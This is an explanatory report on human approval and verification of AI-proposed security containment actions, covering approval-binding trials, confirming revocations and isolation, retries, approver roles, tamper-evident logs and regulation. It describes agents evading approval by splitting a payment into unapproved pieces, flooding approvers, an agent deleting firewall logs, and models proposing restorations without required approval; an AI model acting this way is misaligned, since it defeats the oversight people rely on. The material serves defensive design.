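Kodathala and colleagues tested Agent Step-Up, which ties each approval to a particular action, in 27,108 scripted trials. Attacks that changed the action after approval or reused the approval succeeded every time when an approval covered a whole session, but never succeeded against Agent Step-Up. The researchers describe this result as expected, because an approval that names one action cannot authorize another. The checks also add little delay. The software took about 3.5 milliseconds to process a request and about as long to verify the approval, whereas a person needs at least several seconds to decide.

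They also analysed the design with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks over any number of sessions. It proved that no action runs unless the approver accepted that action, and that each approval causes at most one execution. The first result depends on three assumptions:

- The approver decides from the trusted part of the screen, not from the agent's explanation.
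- Only the owner of the phone can register its key for the first time.
- The page that asks for the signature shows the same action that the phone signs. The phone displays the page, but the component that signs doesn't show what it is signing, so the approver has to rely on the page.

Using Tamarin, Kodathala and colleagues found an attack whenever they removed any one of these assumptions, so a SOC has to secure them by other means. It can register keys in person and protect the server behind the approval page. No software can guarantee that people read the screen, but the SOC can plant test proposals to measure how often they miss something.

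Using a separate phone gave the same result as using a trusted screen on the agent's own computer in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the phone did not cause the other three differences. However, none of the trials involved tampering with the computer's display, which is the danger a phone guards against. A SOC that expects intruders on its analysts' computers therefore still has a reason to use a separate phone.

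An option to "allow similar actions" could make attacks more likely to succeed. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a careless approver who accepted 30% of requests without reading them. An attack that extended one approval to a new recipient succeeded 30% of the time without the option and 70% with it, because one careless approval also covered later actions. For containment, where each target differs, leaving the option out seems wiser.

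Agent Step-Up limits how many requests an agent can make and locks it out after three refusals, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, down from 100%, with a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked differences. The exact figures depend on how often that approver errs, but each request that reaches a person is another chance for them to make a mistake.

Approval also has no effect on actions that the policy allows without it. In one test, the agent split a large payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. This worked every time until the policy capped the total, and never worked after that. For the same reason, an AI system that is allowed to isolate single laptops without approval needs a cap on how many it can isolate per incident.

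## How does anyone know the containment worked?

The sign-in service replied within two seconds that it had accepted the order to revoke the clerk's sessions, but this meant only that it had received the order. The intruder could still have been reading her mail an hour later, because revocations, DNS blocks and isolation orders can all take effect late, and some never do. Confirming containment therefore means testing the account, the domain or the computer itself.

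### Revoked sessions that still work

Many applications check only that an access token is genuine and has not expired. They don't check with the sign-in service whether someone has revoked the session. In Entra ID, an access token lasts one hour by default, according to Microsoft, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) gives 60 to 90 minutes. If the intruder obtained a token just before the revocation at 09:23:54, such an application might accept it until 10:23 or even 10:53.

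Continuous access evaluation (CAE) shortens this period. Entra ID notifies participating applications when an administrator revokes a user's sessions, disables the account or resets the password. Those applications then reject the user's old tokens even if they haven't expired. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate effect but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes, so in this case the old tokens could work until 09:38:54.

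CAE does not cover every Microsoft service or account. Microsoft began with its email, file-sharing and chat services. CAE does not support guest accounts, which companies often give to contractors, and someone editing a shared document may keep access until they close it. Wong (2025) announced support for Azure DevOps, where programmers store code, and noted that users could previously keep access there for up to an hour after their accounts were disabled. In Power Platform, Microsoft's tools for building business applications, Microsoft supports CAE only for the Dataverse database.

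CAE also lengthens token lifetimes, to as much as 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on notifications to end access. If a notification never reached the application, the clerk's intruder could stay until 13:23 the next day. Microsoft says the longer lifetime doesn't weaken security, while Office 365 for IT Pros cautions that it isn't necessarily good. Whether it weakens security depends on how often notifications fail, and Microsoft's guide gives no figure for that.

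The follow-up check is to search each application's log for successful requests from the intruder's session after the time limit. Any such request means that containment failed, but finding none is weaker evidence that it worked, since the intruder may not have tried to make any. In the clerk's case, the sign-in service refused the intruder a new token at 09:51:30, and the system marked the revocation "confirmed", which was at least half an hour too early for any application without CAE.

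### Telling other companies' services

A stolen session may also reach services that other companies run. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three standards, including the Shared Signals Framework, for sending security events between such services. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the event that announces a revoked session.

A service that receives this event may do nothing about it. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues) tells the receiver to acknowledge an event as soon as it has validated and stored it, before processing it further. It also says that events "are not commands", so receivers may ignore them. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) lets each deployment decide whether an event is only information or something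 it must enforce.

The standards do offer a way to check. A service can send a "session presented" event when it sees a session in use. If the event's timestamp is later than the revocation, the revocation hasn't worked there. But a SOC can't assume that a supplier sends these events or even acts on revocations. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026), a draft of minimum requirements, lets a product comply without supporting session revocation. The working group agreed in September to revise the draft and start the review again (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026). For now, a company has to ask each supplier what its product does when it receives a revocation event, and preferably test it.

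### DNS answers that linger

Every DNS record has a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds other computers may store and reuse the record. The domain's owner sets the TTL, typically to between a few minutes and a day.

Suppose an intruder changes a company's DNS record to send visitors to a copy of its website, with a TTL of 3,600 seconds, and staff correct the record at 14:00. A resolver that looked up the name at 13:59 may keep sending visitors to the copy until 14:59. Lowering the TTL at 14:00 doesn't help, because the resolver's stored answer keeps the old TTL. An intruder who can edit the zone can also set a TTL of a day.

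Staff should query the authoritative server immediately to confirm the correction, then query several outside resolvers after the false record's TTL has expired. If one still returns the false address, visitors who use that resolver remain at risk.

A company can make its DNS resolver refuse lookups for a hostile domain immediately. But an infected laptop may have already stored the domain's address, and malware may use an open connection, another resolver or a numeric address. A failed test lookup is therefore not enough to show that the block worked. The SOC should also search firewall logs for traffic to the domain's known addresses. The evidence package that Microsoft Defender collects from a Windows computer includes its stored DNS answers, and staff can clear these from the computer rather than wait for them to expire.

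### Isolating a computer that is switched off

If a computer is offline when an isolation order arrives, Microsoft Defender keeps trying for up to three days. Red Canary's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Isolation Requests Fail* describes a customer whose infected computer came back online after that limit and was never isolated. According to Red Canary, other products keep trying indefinitely, but Microsoft set the limit because orders could otherwise pile up for months.

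The status on screen can also mislead. Trend Micro's products wait 25 minutes, 65 minutes or 24 hours for a result, depending on the product. In the 25-minute product, an order to reconnect a computer stays marked "queued" permanently if it misses the limit. Trend Micro also lists a known issue in which isolation does not block connections that are already open, so an intruder who was already connected could keep working while the console showed the computer as isolated.

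Isolation can also end by accident. On Linux, Defender's isolation stops when an administrator adds or changes a firewall rule on the machine. If a computer sends all its traffic through a VPN, it can't reach Defender's cloud service once isolated, and the SOC can no longer monitor it. Isolation therefore needs repeated checks, including an attempt to connect to the isolated machine from another computer.

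### A check for each action

| Action | What to query | When | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | Its isolation status and open connections; a test connection from another computer | After five minutes, then hourly; if it is offline, when it returns and before the three days end | Any connection except those the isolation allows |
| Disable an account | The account's status; sign-in and application logs | At once; after 15 minutes with CAE, or 90 without | A successful sign-in, or a successful request after the limit |
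| Revoke sessions | Application logs for the old sessions | After 15 minutes with CAE, or 90 without | A successful request from an old session |
| Block a domain | The company's resolver; firewall logs | At once, and after the old answer's TTL | A normal answer, or traffic to the domain's known addresses |
| Freeze DNS changes | The lock; the records; a harmless test edit | At once, and hourly until the freeze ends | The service accepts the edit, or a record differs from the approved version |

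The five-minute and hourly intervals are judgements, while the others follow from the vendors' limits and the TTL. If a check can't reach the system it is testing, the proposal should stay unconfirmed. Software can run all of these checks, but the AI system that proposed the action should not report the result.

### When the connection drops

If the executor sends the sign-in service a command to disable an account and the connection fails before a reply arrives, the proposal enters the "outcome unknown" state.

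Resending the order without checking the account's current state could lock out an employee whose account an analyst has since re-enabled. Revoking sessions a second time would also end the session that the clerk opened after resetting her password.

A safe retry has three parts:

1. The executor attaches a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, to the original order.
2. After a lost reply, it waits briefly and reads the account's status. If the account is disabled, the executor stops there.
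3. If the account is still active, the executor resends the order with the same identifier, so that a service that supports such identifiers can ignore a repeat.

The identifier matters even with the check, because the executor may read an out-of-date copy of the account. Without the identifier, the first order could take effect just after the check, and the second order would then run too.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested this method in a simulator with two office tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice. At the highest failure rate, an agent that retried blindly duplicated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. Checking first and using identifiers reduced both to 20%. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers had told the other agent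 to retry without checking. Each figure also comes from only 25 runs.

In a separate test, checking and never retrying did slightly better than checking and then retrying, though the difference could be chance. A SOC can't use that policy alone, because if a containment order really was lost, the intruder would remain free. The SOC would have to page someone instead of retrying.

Mansoor and colleagues compute the identifier partly from a rounded time, so a late retry could get a new identifier and cause the action to run twice. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by deriving the identifier from the approval.

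### Comparing the result with what the approver accepted

The checks described so far test whether the intended change happened, but not whether anything else changed. When Defender "contains" a user, it blocks the account's traffic to protected machines. According to Microsoft, enforcing this on a domain controller also edits a security policy there and starts a synchronisation across the company's domain controllers. Microsoft expects this side effect, but an approver who had read only "contain this user" would not know about it.

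EffectMatch, a system that *Beyond Approved Actions* introduced in September 2026, looks for such differences. Before the action, the organisation lists every lasting change it accepts. Afterwards, EffectMatch collects the changes that actually occurred and reaches one of three verdicts:

- **Exact:** it has seen every change, and they match the list.
- **Diverged:** it has seen every change, and something is missing, extra or different.
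- **Indeterminate:** it can't establish that it has seen every change.

Where the software allows, EffectMatch checks changes before they become permanent. In the paper's example, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and a hidden rule in the database also creates a notification. EffectMatch runs both changes provisionally, finds the extra one and cancels both. If a remote service offers no provisional mode, EffectMatch reads the result afterwards and stops any later steps that depend on it.

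The main experiment used twelve tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. The researchers wrote out the correct result of each task in advance, introduced four kinds of fault and ran each combination three times. They compared EffectMatch with accepting every result and with cancelling whenever a tool reported an error.

| Fault | Wrong results saved: accept everything | Wrong results saved: cancel on error | Wrong results saved: EffectMatch |
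|---|---|---|---|
| A change left out | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| A change made twice | 9 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| A wrong value | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| An extra change | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

In every run without a fault, all three methods saved the right result. In the other 27 runs with a repeated change, the repetition was harmless. EffectMatch accepted all 27, while cancelling on error needlessly blocked 12. The checks added about a millisecond to a typical task.

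The perfect score is less surprising than it looks, because a program given the correct list of changes and a record of every actual change should detect a difference. Writing that list and recording every change is harder. For example, a SOC's list for isolating a server would have to include every virtual machine that loses its connection.

The tests covered databases, simulated businesses and the code-hosting site GitHub, but no security tools. Defender and Entra ID probably resemble GitHub most, because a SOC can't isolate a laptop provisionally and inspect the result before making it final. On GitHub, EffectMatch detected all 40 altered titles and blocked the next step, but the titles stayed altered. For containment, it would therefore mostly raise an alarm after the action had taken effect.

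It would also sometimes stop correct work. In 90 runs, the researchers made the program exit after it had saved a correct change but before it had recorded the verdict. All 90 then waited for someone to reconcile them. Because approvals in EffectMatch work only once, an unresolved order also needs a new approval. That is sensible for a payment, but during an attack, resending the same order with the same identifier seems better, provided the receiving service is known to ignore duplicates.

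### Merged but not deployed

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a similar problem in repairing software vulnerabilities. The company's AI agents write fixes, and engineers merge them into its code. A merged fix protects a server only once that server runs the new version. In follow-up checks, OpenAI found that some merged fixes had not reached every server, though it doesn't say how many.

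The company expanded its checks but did not turn on the function that would automatically reopen a repair when its check failed, because it first had to work out how to allow for normal deployment delays. A SOC has the same problem when it tests a revocation after one minute and mistakes an ordinary delay for a failure.

The comparison is limited. A SOC has far less time to wait for a second check, because it is containing an intruder who is already inside, whereas a fix addresses a weakness that attackers may not have found. OpenAI also reports rolling back just 0.53% of its fixes, but that rate is a poor guide to how often containment would need reversing, because engineers can test a fix on a copy of the software before releasing it.

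### What a rollback can restore

Most containment actions have an opposite, but reversing one doesn't restore what people lost in the meantime.

| Action | How to undo it | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | Reconnect it | Missed deadlines and interrupted transfers |
| Disable an account | Re-enable it | Payments or backups that the account should have run |
| Revoke sessions | Nobody can; the user signs in again | Unsaved work |
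| Block a domain | Remove the block and wait for stored refusals to expire | Orders and messages that failed |
| Freeze DNS changes | Remove the lock | A missed certificate renewal or migration |

Undoing a mistaken action can take longer than the mistake lasted. Microsoft says that after an administrator re-enables an account, the change typically takes 15 minutes to reach SharePoint and Teams, and 35 to 40 minutes to reach Exchange, the email service. An employee whose account was disabled for ten minutes could therefore lose email for 50 minutes.

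Reconnecting a computer can fail too. Microsoft warns that machines behind a web proxy might not recover from full isolation, and recommends selective isolation for them. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* gives troubleshooting steps for a computer that won't reconnect, including checking whether the analyst has permission to release it. As a last resort, Microsoft provides a script, valid for three days, that forces the release of a particular Windows computer.

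Evidence may be the hardest thing to recover after containment. Cutting a connection removes the chance to watch what the intruder does next, and stopping a program erases its memory. Defender's evidence package records running programs, network connections and stored DNS answers, so collecting it before isolation preserves more evidence. But waiting to isolate gives the intruder extra time, and collection can fail on a laptop with a low battery. If the intruder is copying files, the SOC should isolate first, even though this loses some evidence.

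### Why undoing may need approval

A rollback removes a protection, so an intruder can benefit from one. A caller who persuades the help desk that an account was disabled by mistake can get back in without any hacking. AI systems may also restore things too readily. In the test by Barbieri and colleagues, most of the actions that models proposed without the required approval were restorations.

The rollback also has to restore the earlier state, and reversing the action doesn't always do that. Suppose the AI system disables a former employee's account that was already disabled by staff. Undoing this by enabling the account would open it to anyone with the old password. The executor should record the account's status before acting and restore that status during rollback. Similarly, if two proposals isolated the same laptop for different reasons, withdrawing one should not reconnect the laptop.

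Approval makes rollback slower, so people cut off by mistake stay cut off longer, possibly for days. Microsoft Defender contains a user without human approval, but only a Global Administrator can reverse the containment, and Microsoft says to reserve that role for emergencies. A small company might have nobody with that role awake at night. If nobody reverses the containment, it lifts automatically within five days.

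A SOC could make approval of a rollback depend on the reason for it. If the alarm was false, an analyst who has checked the evidence should be able to reconnect a laptop quickly. If the attack was real, the approver should first confirm that staff have removed the malware, reset the password and revoked any sessions the intruder opened. In both cases, the system should then test the connection again, because an order to reconnect, like an order to isolate, can be accepted without being carried out.

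## Who may approve, and what record must remain?

If only one senior administrator may approve isolating a server, there might be nobody available at three in the morning. Letting every analyst approve it means that an intruder who steals any analyst's account can take servers offline. An organisation can balance these risks by assigning the right to approve by role, kind of action or ownership of the affected system.

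Kaspersky's *Approving playbooks or response actions* describes approval rights that depend on role. Even a junior analyst may approve the launch of a playbook, but only an administrator or someone with the separate role of Approver may approve a response action inside it. The second approval is optional, so if a team doesn't turn it on, a junior analyst who approves the launch presumably approves every action in the playbook at once.

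A system's owners matter to approval because they know what depends on it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Nelson et al., NIST, 2025) notes that owners may have valuable insights into priorities, and that an organisation's leaders may keep for themselves the decision to shut down a critical service. But an owner who would be blamed for an outage, and not for a breach, has a reason to refuse containment. It therefore seems better for the SOC to decide and the owner to advise, except where an outage could endanger people, as on a hospital ward.

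Asking the owner for approval also requires knowing who the owner is. CISA's *Mitigate DNS Infrastructure Tampering* notes that different parts of an organisation often manage different domains and records, and that many organisations have no central view of them. A proposal to freeze a DNS zone could therefore reach someone who has never managed it.

### Approval settings in Trend Vision One

In June 2024 Trend Micro added approval settings to Trend Vision One, its platform for detecting and responding to attacks. For each response action, such as isolating a computer, an administrator chooses who may approve it from the accounts whose role already includes approval permission. For a remote shell session, in which an analyst types commands on someone else's computer, the administrator also sets how long approved access lasts.

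The setup steps distinguish between actions but not between machines, so the same people would receive requests to isolate a laptop and a domain controller. Trend Micro's managed service, in which the company's staff respond to attacks for a customer, does distinguish between machines. The customer can let certain actions run without approval on all computers, on all except those in a list, or only on those in a list. Trend Micro identifies the listed computers by hostname, so a machine given an old machine's name is treated as the old one was.

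These settings are also separate, so requiring approval for isolation in the main response tool does not affect the managed service or automated playbooks. A company could believe that every isolation needs approval while a playbook isolates computers without it. The company can be sure only by testing each route.

Unanswered requests expire after seven days. That is far too long for containment, because an approver could still isolate a laptop on six-day-old evidence. Anyone who can edit the settings could also remove the approval step, so changes to the settings need a second person's approval too.

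### Keeping the proposer and the approver apart

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises that designers or operators should decide when an action needs a person's approval. The AI agent should not make that decision or be able to change its own permissions.

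The agencies also describe the "confused deputy", a trusted agent that takes an action its user isn't authorized to take. Suppose an analyst may approve proposals but not write them. The analyst could ask the AI system to propose disabling a colleague's account, then approve the proposal. The proposal would appear to come from the AI system, so the software should count whoever prompted a proposal as one of its proposers and send it to somebody else for approval.

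Engineers who can edit stored proposals or the AI system's instructions should not also approve containment actions. If they could, an intruder who stole one engineer's account could write a false proposal and approve it. A small company may have only one person on duty at night, who does all these jobs. It could let that person isolate laptops alone, have a colleague review the decisions in the morning, and require a call to someone else for anything larger.

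The agencies suggest that several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. Agents built on the same model may share its errors, and one planted log entry could mislead them all, so it is better to treat their agreement as another automatic check than as an approval.

### When to ask two people

ServiceNow's *Create Approval Rules* describes a product that can require one or more approvers before someone applies an advanced response to a data-loss incident. When several rules match, the one with the lowest order number runs first, so a team should test that a broad rule that requires one approver doesn't take precedence over a strict rule that requires two.

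A second approver catches more mistakes but adds delay and another chance of a wrong refusal. Suppose each approver independently catches 80% of wrong proposals and refuses 2% of sound ones, and the action runs only if both accept. Together they catch 96% of wrong proposals, since only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% get past both, but they also refuse about 4% of sound ones. If each takes six minutes on average, with the random variation assumed in the queue model, the later of the two answers arrives after nine minutes on average.

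The earlier cost comparison assumed that 5% of proposals are wrong and that wrongly isolating a domain controller costs $500,000. With those figures, the second approver prevents another 0.05 × 0.16 × $500,000 = $4,000 of expected harm. The added cost is about $2,350, made up of $475 for the longer delay, $10 for the review and roughly $1,860 for the extra wrong refusals. For a laptop, the second approver would prevent only $160 of expected harm at the same added cost.

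The result for the domain controller depends heavily on the assumed $1,000 cost of a six-minute delay. If that delay costs more than about $4,500, the second approver does more harm than good. Two people reading the same screen may also miss the same error, which would make the 96% estimate too high. Two approvals therefore suit decisions where a mistake is expensive and a few minutes matter little, such as permanent deletion. For a domain controller, one person could approve a partial block immediately while two consider full isolation.

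A company might assign the rights like this:

| Decision | Who approves | Whom the system also notifies |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Any analyst on duty | The employee's manager |
| Disable a service account | A senior analyst | The owner of the program that uses it |
| Freeze DNS changes | Any analyst on duty | The team that manages the zone |
| Isolate a domain controller | Two senior analysts | The head of IT |
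| Lift a DNS freeze after a real attack | A senior analyst and someone who manages the zone | The head of incident response |
| Change the approval rules | Two administrators, neither of whom proposed the change | The whole SOC |

### Proving who the approver is

An intruder who controls a company's sign-in service may be able to sign in as an approver. The intruder could then reject every correct proposal, or approve one that isolates the SOC's own monitoring server. Approval by email carries a similar risk. Trend Micro lets customers of its managed service approve or reject a request from the email notification without opening the console, so anyone who has broken into the mailbox may be able to do the same.

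Owners of domain names faced this problem years ago. In late 2018, security organisations began to notice attackers stealing the passwords of accounts that could change DNS records. CISA's *ED 19-01* explains that the attackers replaced the address of a website or mail server with that of their own machine, read the traffic, and could pass it on to the real server. Because they controlled the records, they could also obtain valid encryption certificates for the domain, so visitors saw no warning. According to Infoblox, which relayed findings by FireEye and Cisco, the attacks affected dozens of domains belonging to governments, telecommunications companies and internet infrastructure providers in the Middle East, North Africa, Europe and North America.

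CISA issued Emergency Directive 19-01 in January 2019, after the attacks had affected several US government agencies. It gave civilian agencies ten business days to check their public DNS records, change the passwords of every account that could edit them, and add a second sign-in factor. Agencies also had to watch public logs for certificates they had not requested. *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives* (Smith, 2026) reported that CISA closed the directive in January 2026. According to HSToday, CISA concluded that the directive had met its objectives and that changes in practice had made it obsolete.

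The directive made accounts harder to steal, and an older safeguard, registry lock, limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. A company buys its domain through a registrar, while a registry keeps the central list of domains with a given ending and the name servers that answer for each. Verisign is the registry for .com. To change a locked domain, the customer asks the registrar, and an authorised person there asks Verisign to unlock it. Verisign then phones that person, who must give an individual security phrase. Verisign said in a statement quoted by Domain Name Wire that only a small number of trusted contacts at each registrar may make such requests.

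Registry lock has gaps that a SOC should not copy. It protects the list of name servers but not the records on those servers, so an attacker with access to the DNS hosting account can still redirect a website. The call confirms only the identity of the registrar's employee, so the registrar has to verify the customer itself. The phrase unlocks the domain without specifying the change, whereas a signed approval covers one exact action.

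A SOC can verify an approver by calling a number that the approver registered in advance. The SOC should place the call itself and store the number outside the company's directory, because an intruder could edit the directory. The approver should give a phrase and repeat the action and its target, because software can imitate a familiar voice. A key on a phone that the approver registered in person is faster and also works when the company's accounts are compromised, provided the approval service doesn't depend on the same sign-in system. Under either method, nobody should decide on a proposal about their own account.

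A phone call takes minutes. That delay is acceptable for registry lock because companies rarely change their name servers, and because the call delays removing a protection rather than adding one. The same reasoning favours phone confirmation for rollbacks and changes to the approval rules. Requiring a call before isolating each laptop would slow containment for little benefit, unless the SOC suspects that the intruder already controls the sign-in service.

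### A record that a later reader can use

The record needs copies of what the system and the approver used, not just links. When an investigator reviews the decision months later, the company may have deleted the logs that the proposal cited, and the approver may have changed jobs. The investigator also can't reconstruct the decision by running the AI system again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that identical prompts can produce different actions.

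| What the reader wants to know | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| What the AI system proposed | The full proposal, who prompted it, and the versions of the model and its instructions |
| What the proposal rested on | Copies of the evidence, with the time the system fetched each item |
| Why a person did or didn't have to approve | The version of the rules and the result of the check |
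| What the approver saw | The screen as it appeared, including warnings and missing evidence |
| Who decided | Name, role at the time, how the system confirmed the person's identity, the answer and the reason |
| What happened next | The exact command, the follow-up test and any rollback |

Sentinel-RL, the research system from Indiana University, keeps a signed ledger that nobody is supposed to edit. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report that risk officers repeatedly called the ledger the system's most critical asset. It records the policy version, confidence score, evidence and time for each decision. The paper is inconsistent about whether the ledger also holds the state of the network or only a digest of that state. A digest can prove that a saved copy of the state is unaltered, but nobody can rebuild the state from a digest, so a copy must also be kept.

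The paper's approval log records the analyst for every executed action. A log limited to executed actions would omit rejected and expired proposals, but an investigator may most need to understand a decision not to act, as was the case at Target.

Intruders have reason to destroy such records, and an AI agent can do it for them. In an example from the five countries' guidance, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete one before it goes ahead. A separate logging service can record the AI system's proposals instead. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) recommends collecting logs on a separate platform that defenders monitor and protect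 from tampering.

A hash chain makes tampering visible. Each entry contains a digest of the entry before it, so if someone edits an old entry, its digest no longer matches the one in the next entry. The chain alone doesn't expose an intruder who recomputes every later digest or removes the newest entries, because the remaining digests still match. The system should therefore send its latest digest, perhaps every hour, to storage that the company's own administrators can't alter. Restoring lost entries requires a separate copy of the log. Neither measure helps if an entry was false when the system wrote it.

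The record also has to last. Trend Micro keeps its managed service's requests for 60 days, but some intruders go unnoticed for longer, so customers who want a history need to save the requests elsewhere.

### What government guidance asks for

NIST advises organisations to write down which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, and to give the people in those roles the authority they need. If an outside company helps with incidents, the contract should state what that company may do on the customer's behalf, such as immediately deactivating a service.

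This guidance does not require human approval for containment. The examples of containment in NIST's broader Cybersecurity Framework, reproduced in Cloudaware's *RS.MI-01*, include automatic action by security software, manual action by staff, and action by an outside company.

The five countries' guidance on AI agents, published in May 2026, is stricter. It advises against letting agents take any high-impact action without prior human approval. It gives examples of damaging errors, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, but leaves each organisation to classify its own actions. It also recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this last recommendation would exclude most containment, since even disabling an ordinary account requires access to a sensitive system.

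Two months later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging about defence. It wrote that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders", but still asked for clear approval points on higher-risk activities and a way to review agents' actions and reverse them where necessary. A Digital Transformation Agency standard for Australian government bodies calls for safeguards that agents cannot bypass and for human review and audit records at each decision point.

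On 1 December 2026, after numerous intrusions in which attackers used AI agents, CISA advised organisations to designate people who may perform "preapproved and tested containment actions". The organisation approves each action in advance, and a designated person then decides when to use it. This saves time without giving the decision to an AI system, although CISA does not address whether an agent could perform the preapproved action itself.

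The AI system may also be the source of the incident. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency listed ten voluntary practices for such cases. A SOC needs at least one person who can revoke its agent's access without needing the agent to propose it.

### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its article on human oversight, Article 14, covers only AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 does not generally require approval before each action, so a system that acts immediately and lets staff intervene could comply.

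The EU AI Act requires two people only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Other articles require high-risk systems to record events automatically and their users to keep the logs for at least six months. That is three times as long as Trend Micro keeps its requests.

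Most SOC tools probably fall outside these rules. The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, but Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A recital guides how courts read the law but can't override its articles. The word "solely" also limits the exclusion, since an AI system that contains cyberattacks on a water company and also regulates its pipe pressure would be hard to describe as intended only for cybersecurity.

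A security tool could also qualify as high-risk because of its effect on employees. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, which might cover software that scores staff as possible insider threats. A company that uses such a score to disable accounts should get legal advice on that use.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure and employment. For AI built into certain products that EU safety law regulates, such as toys and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028.
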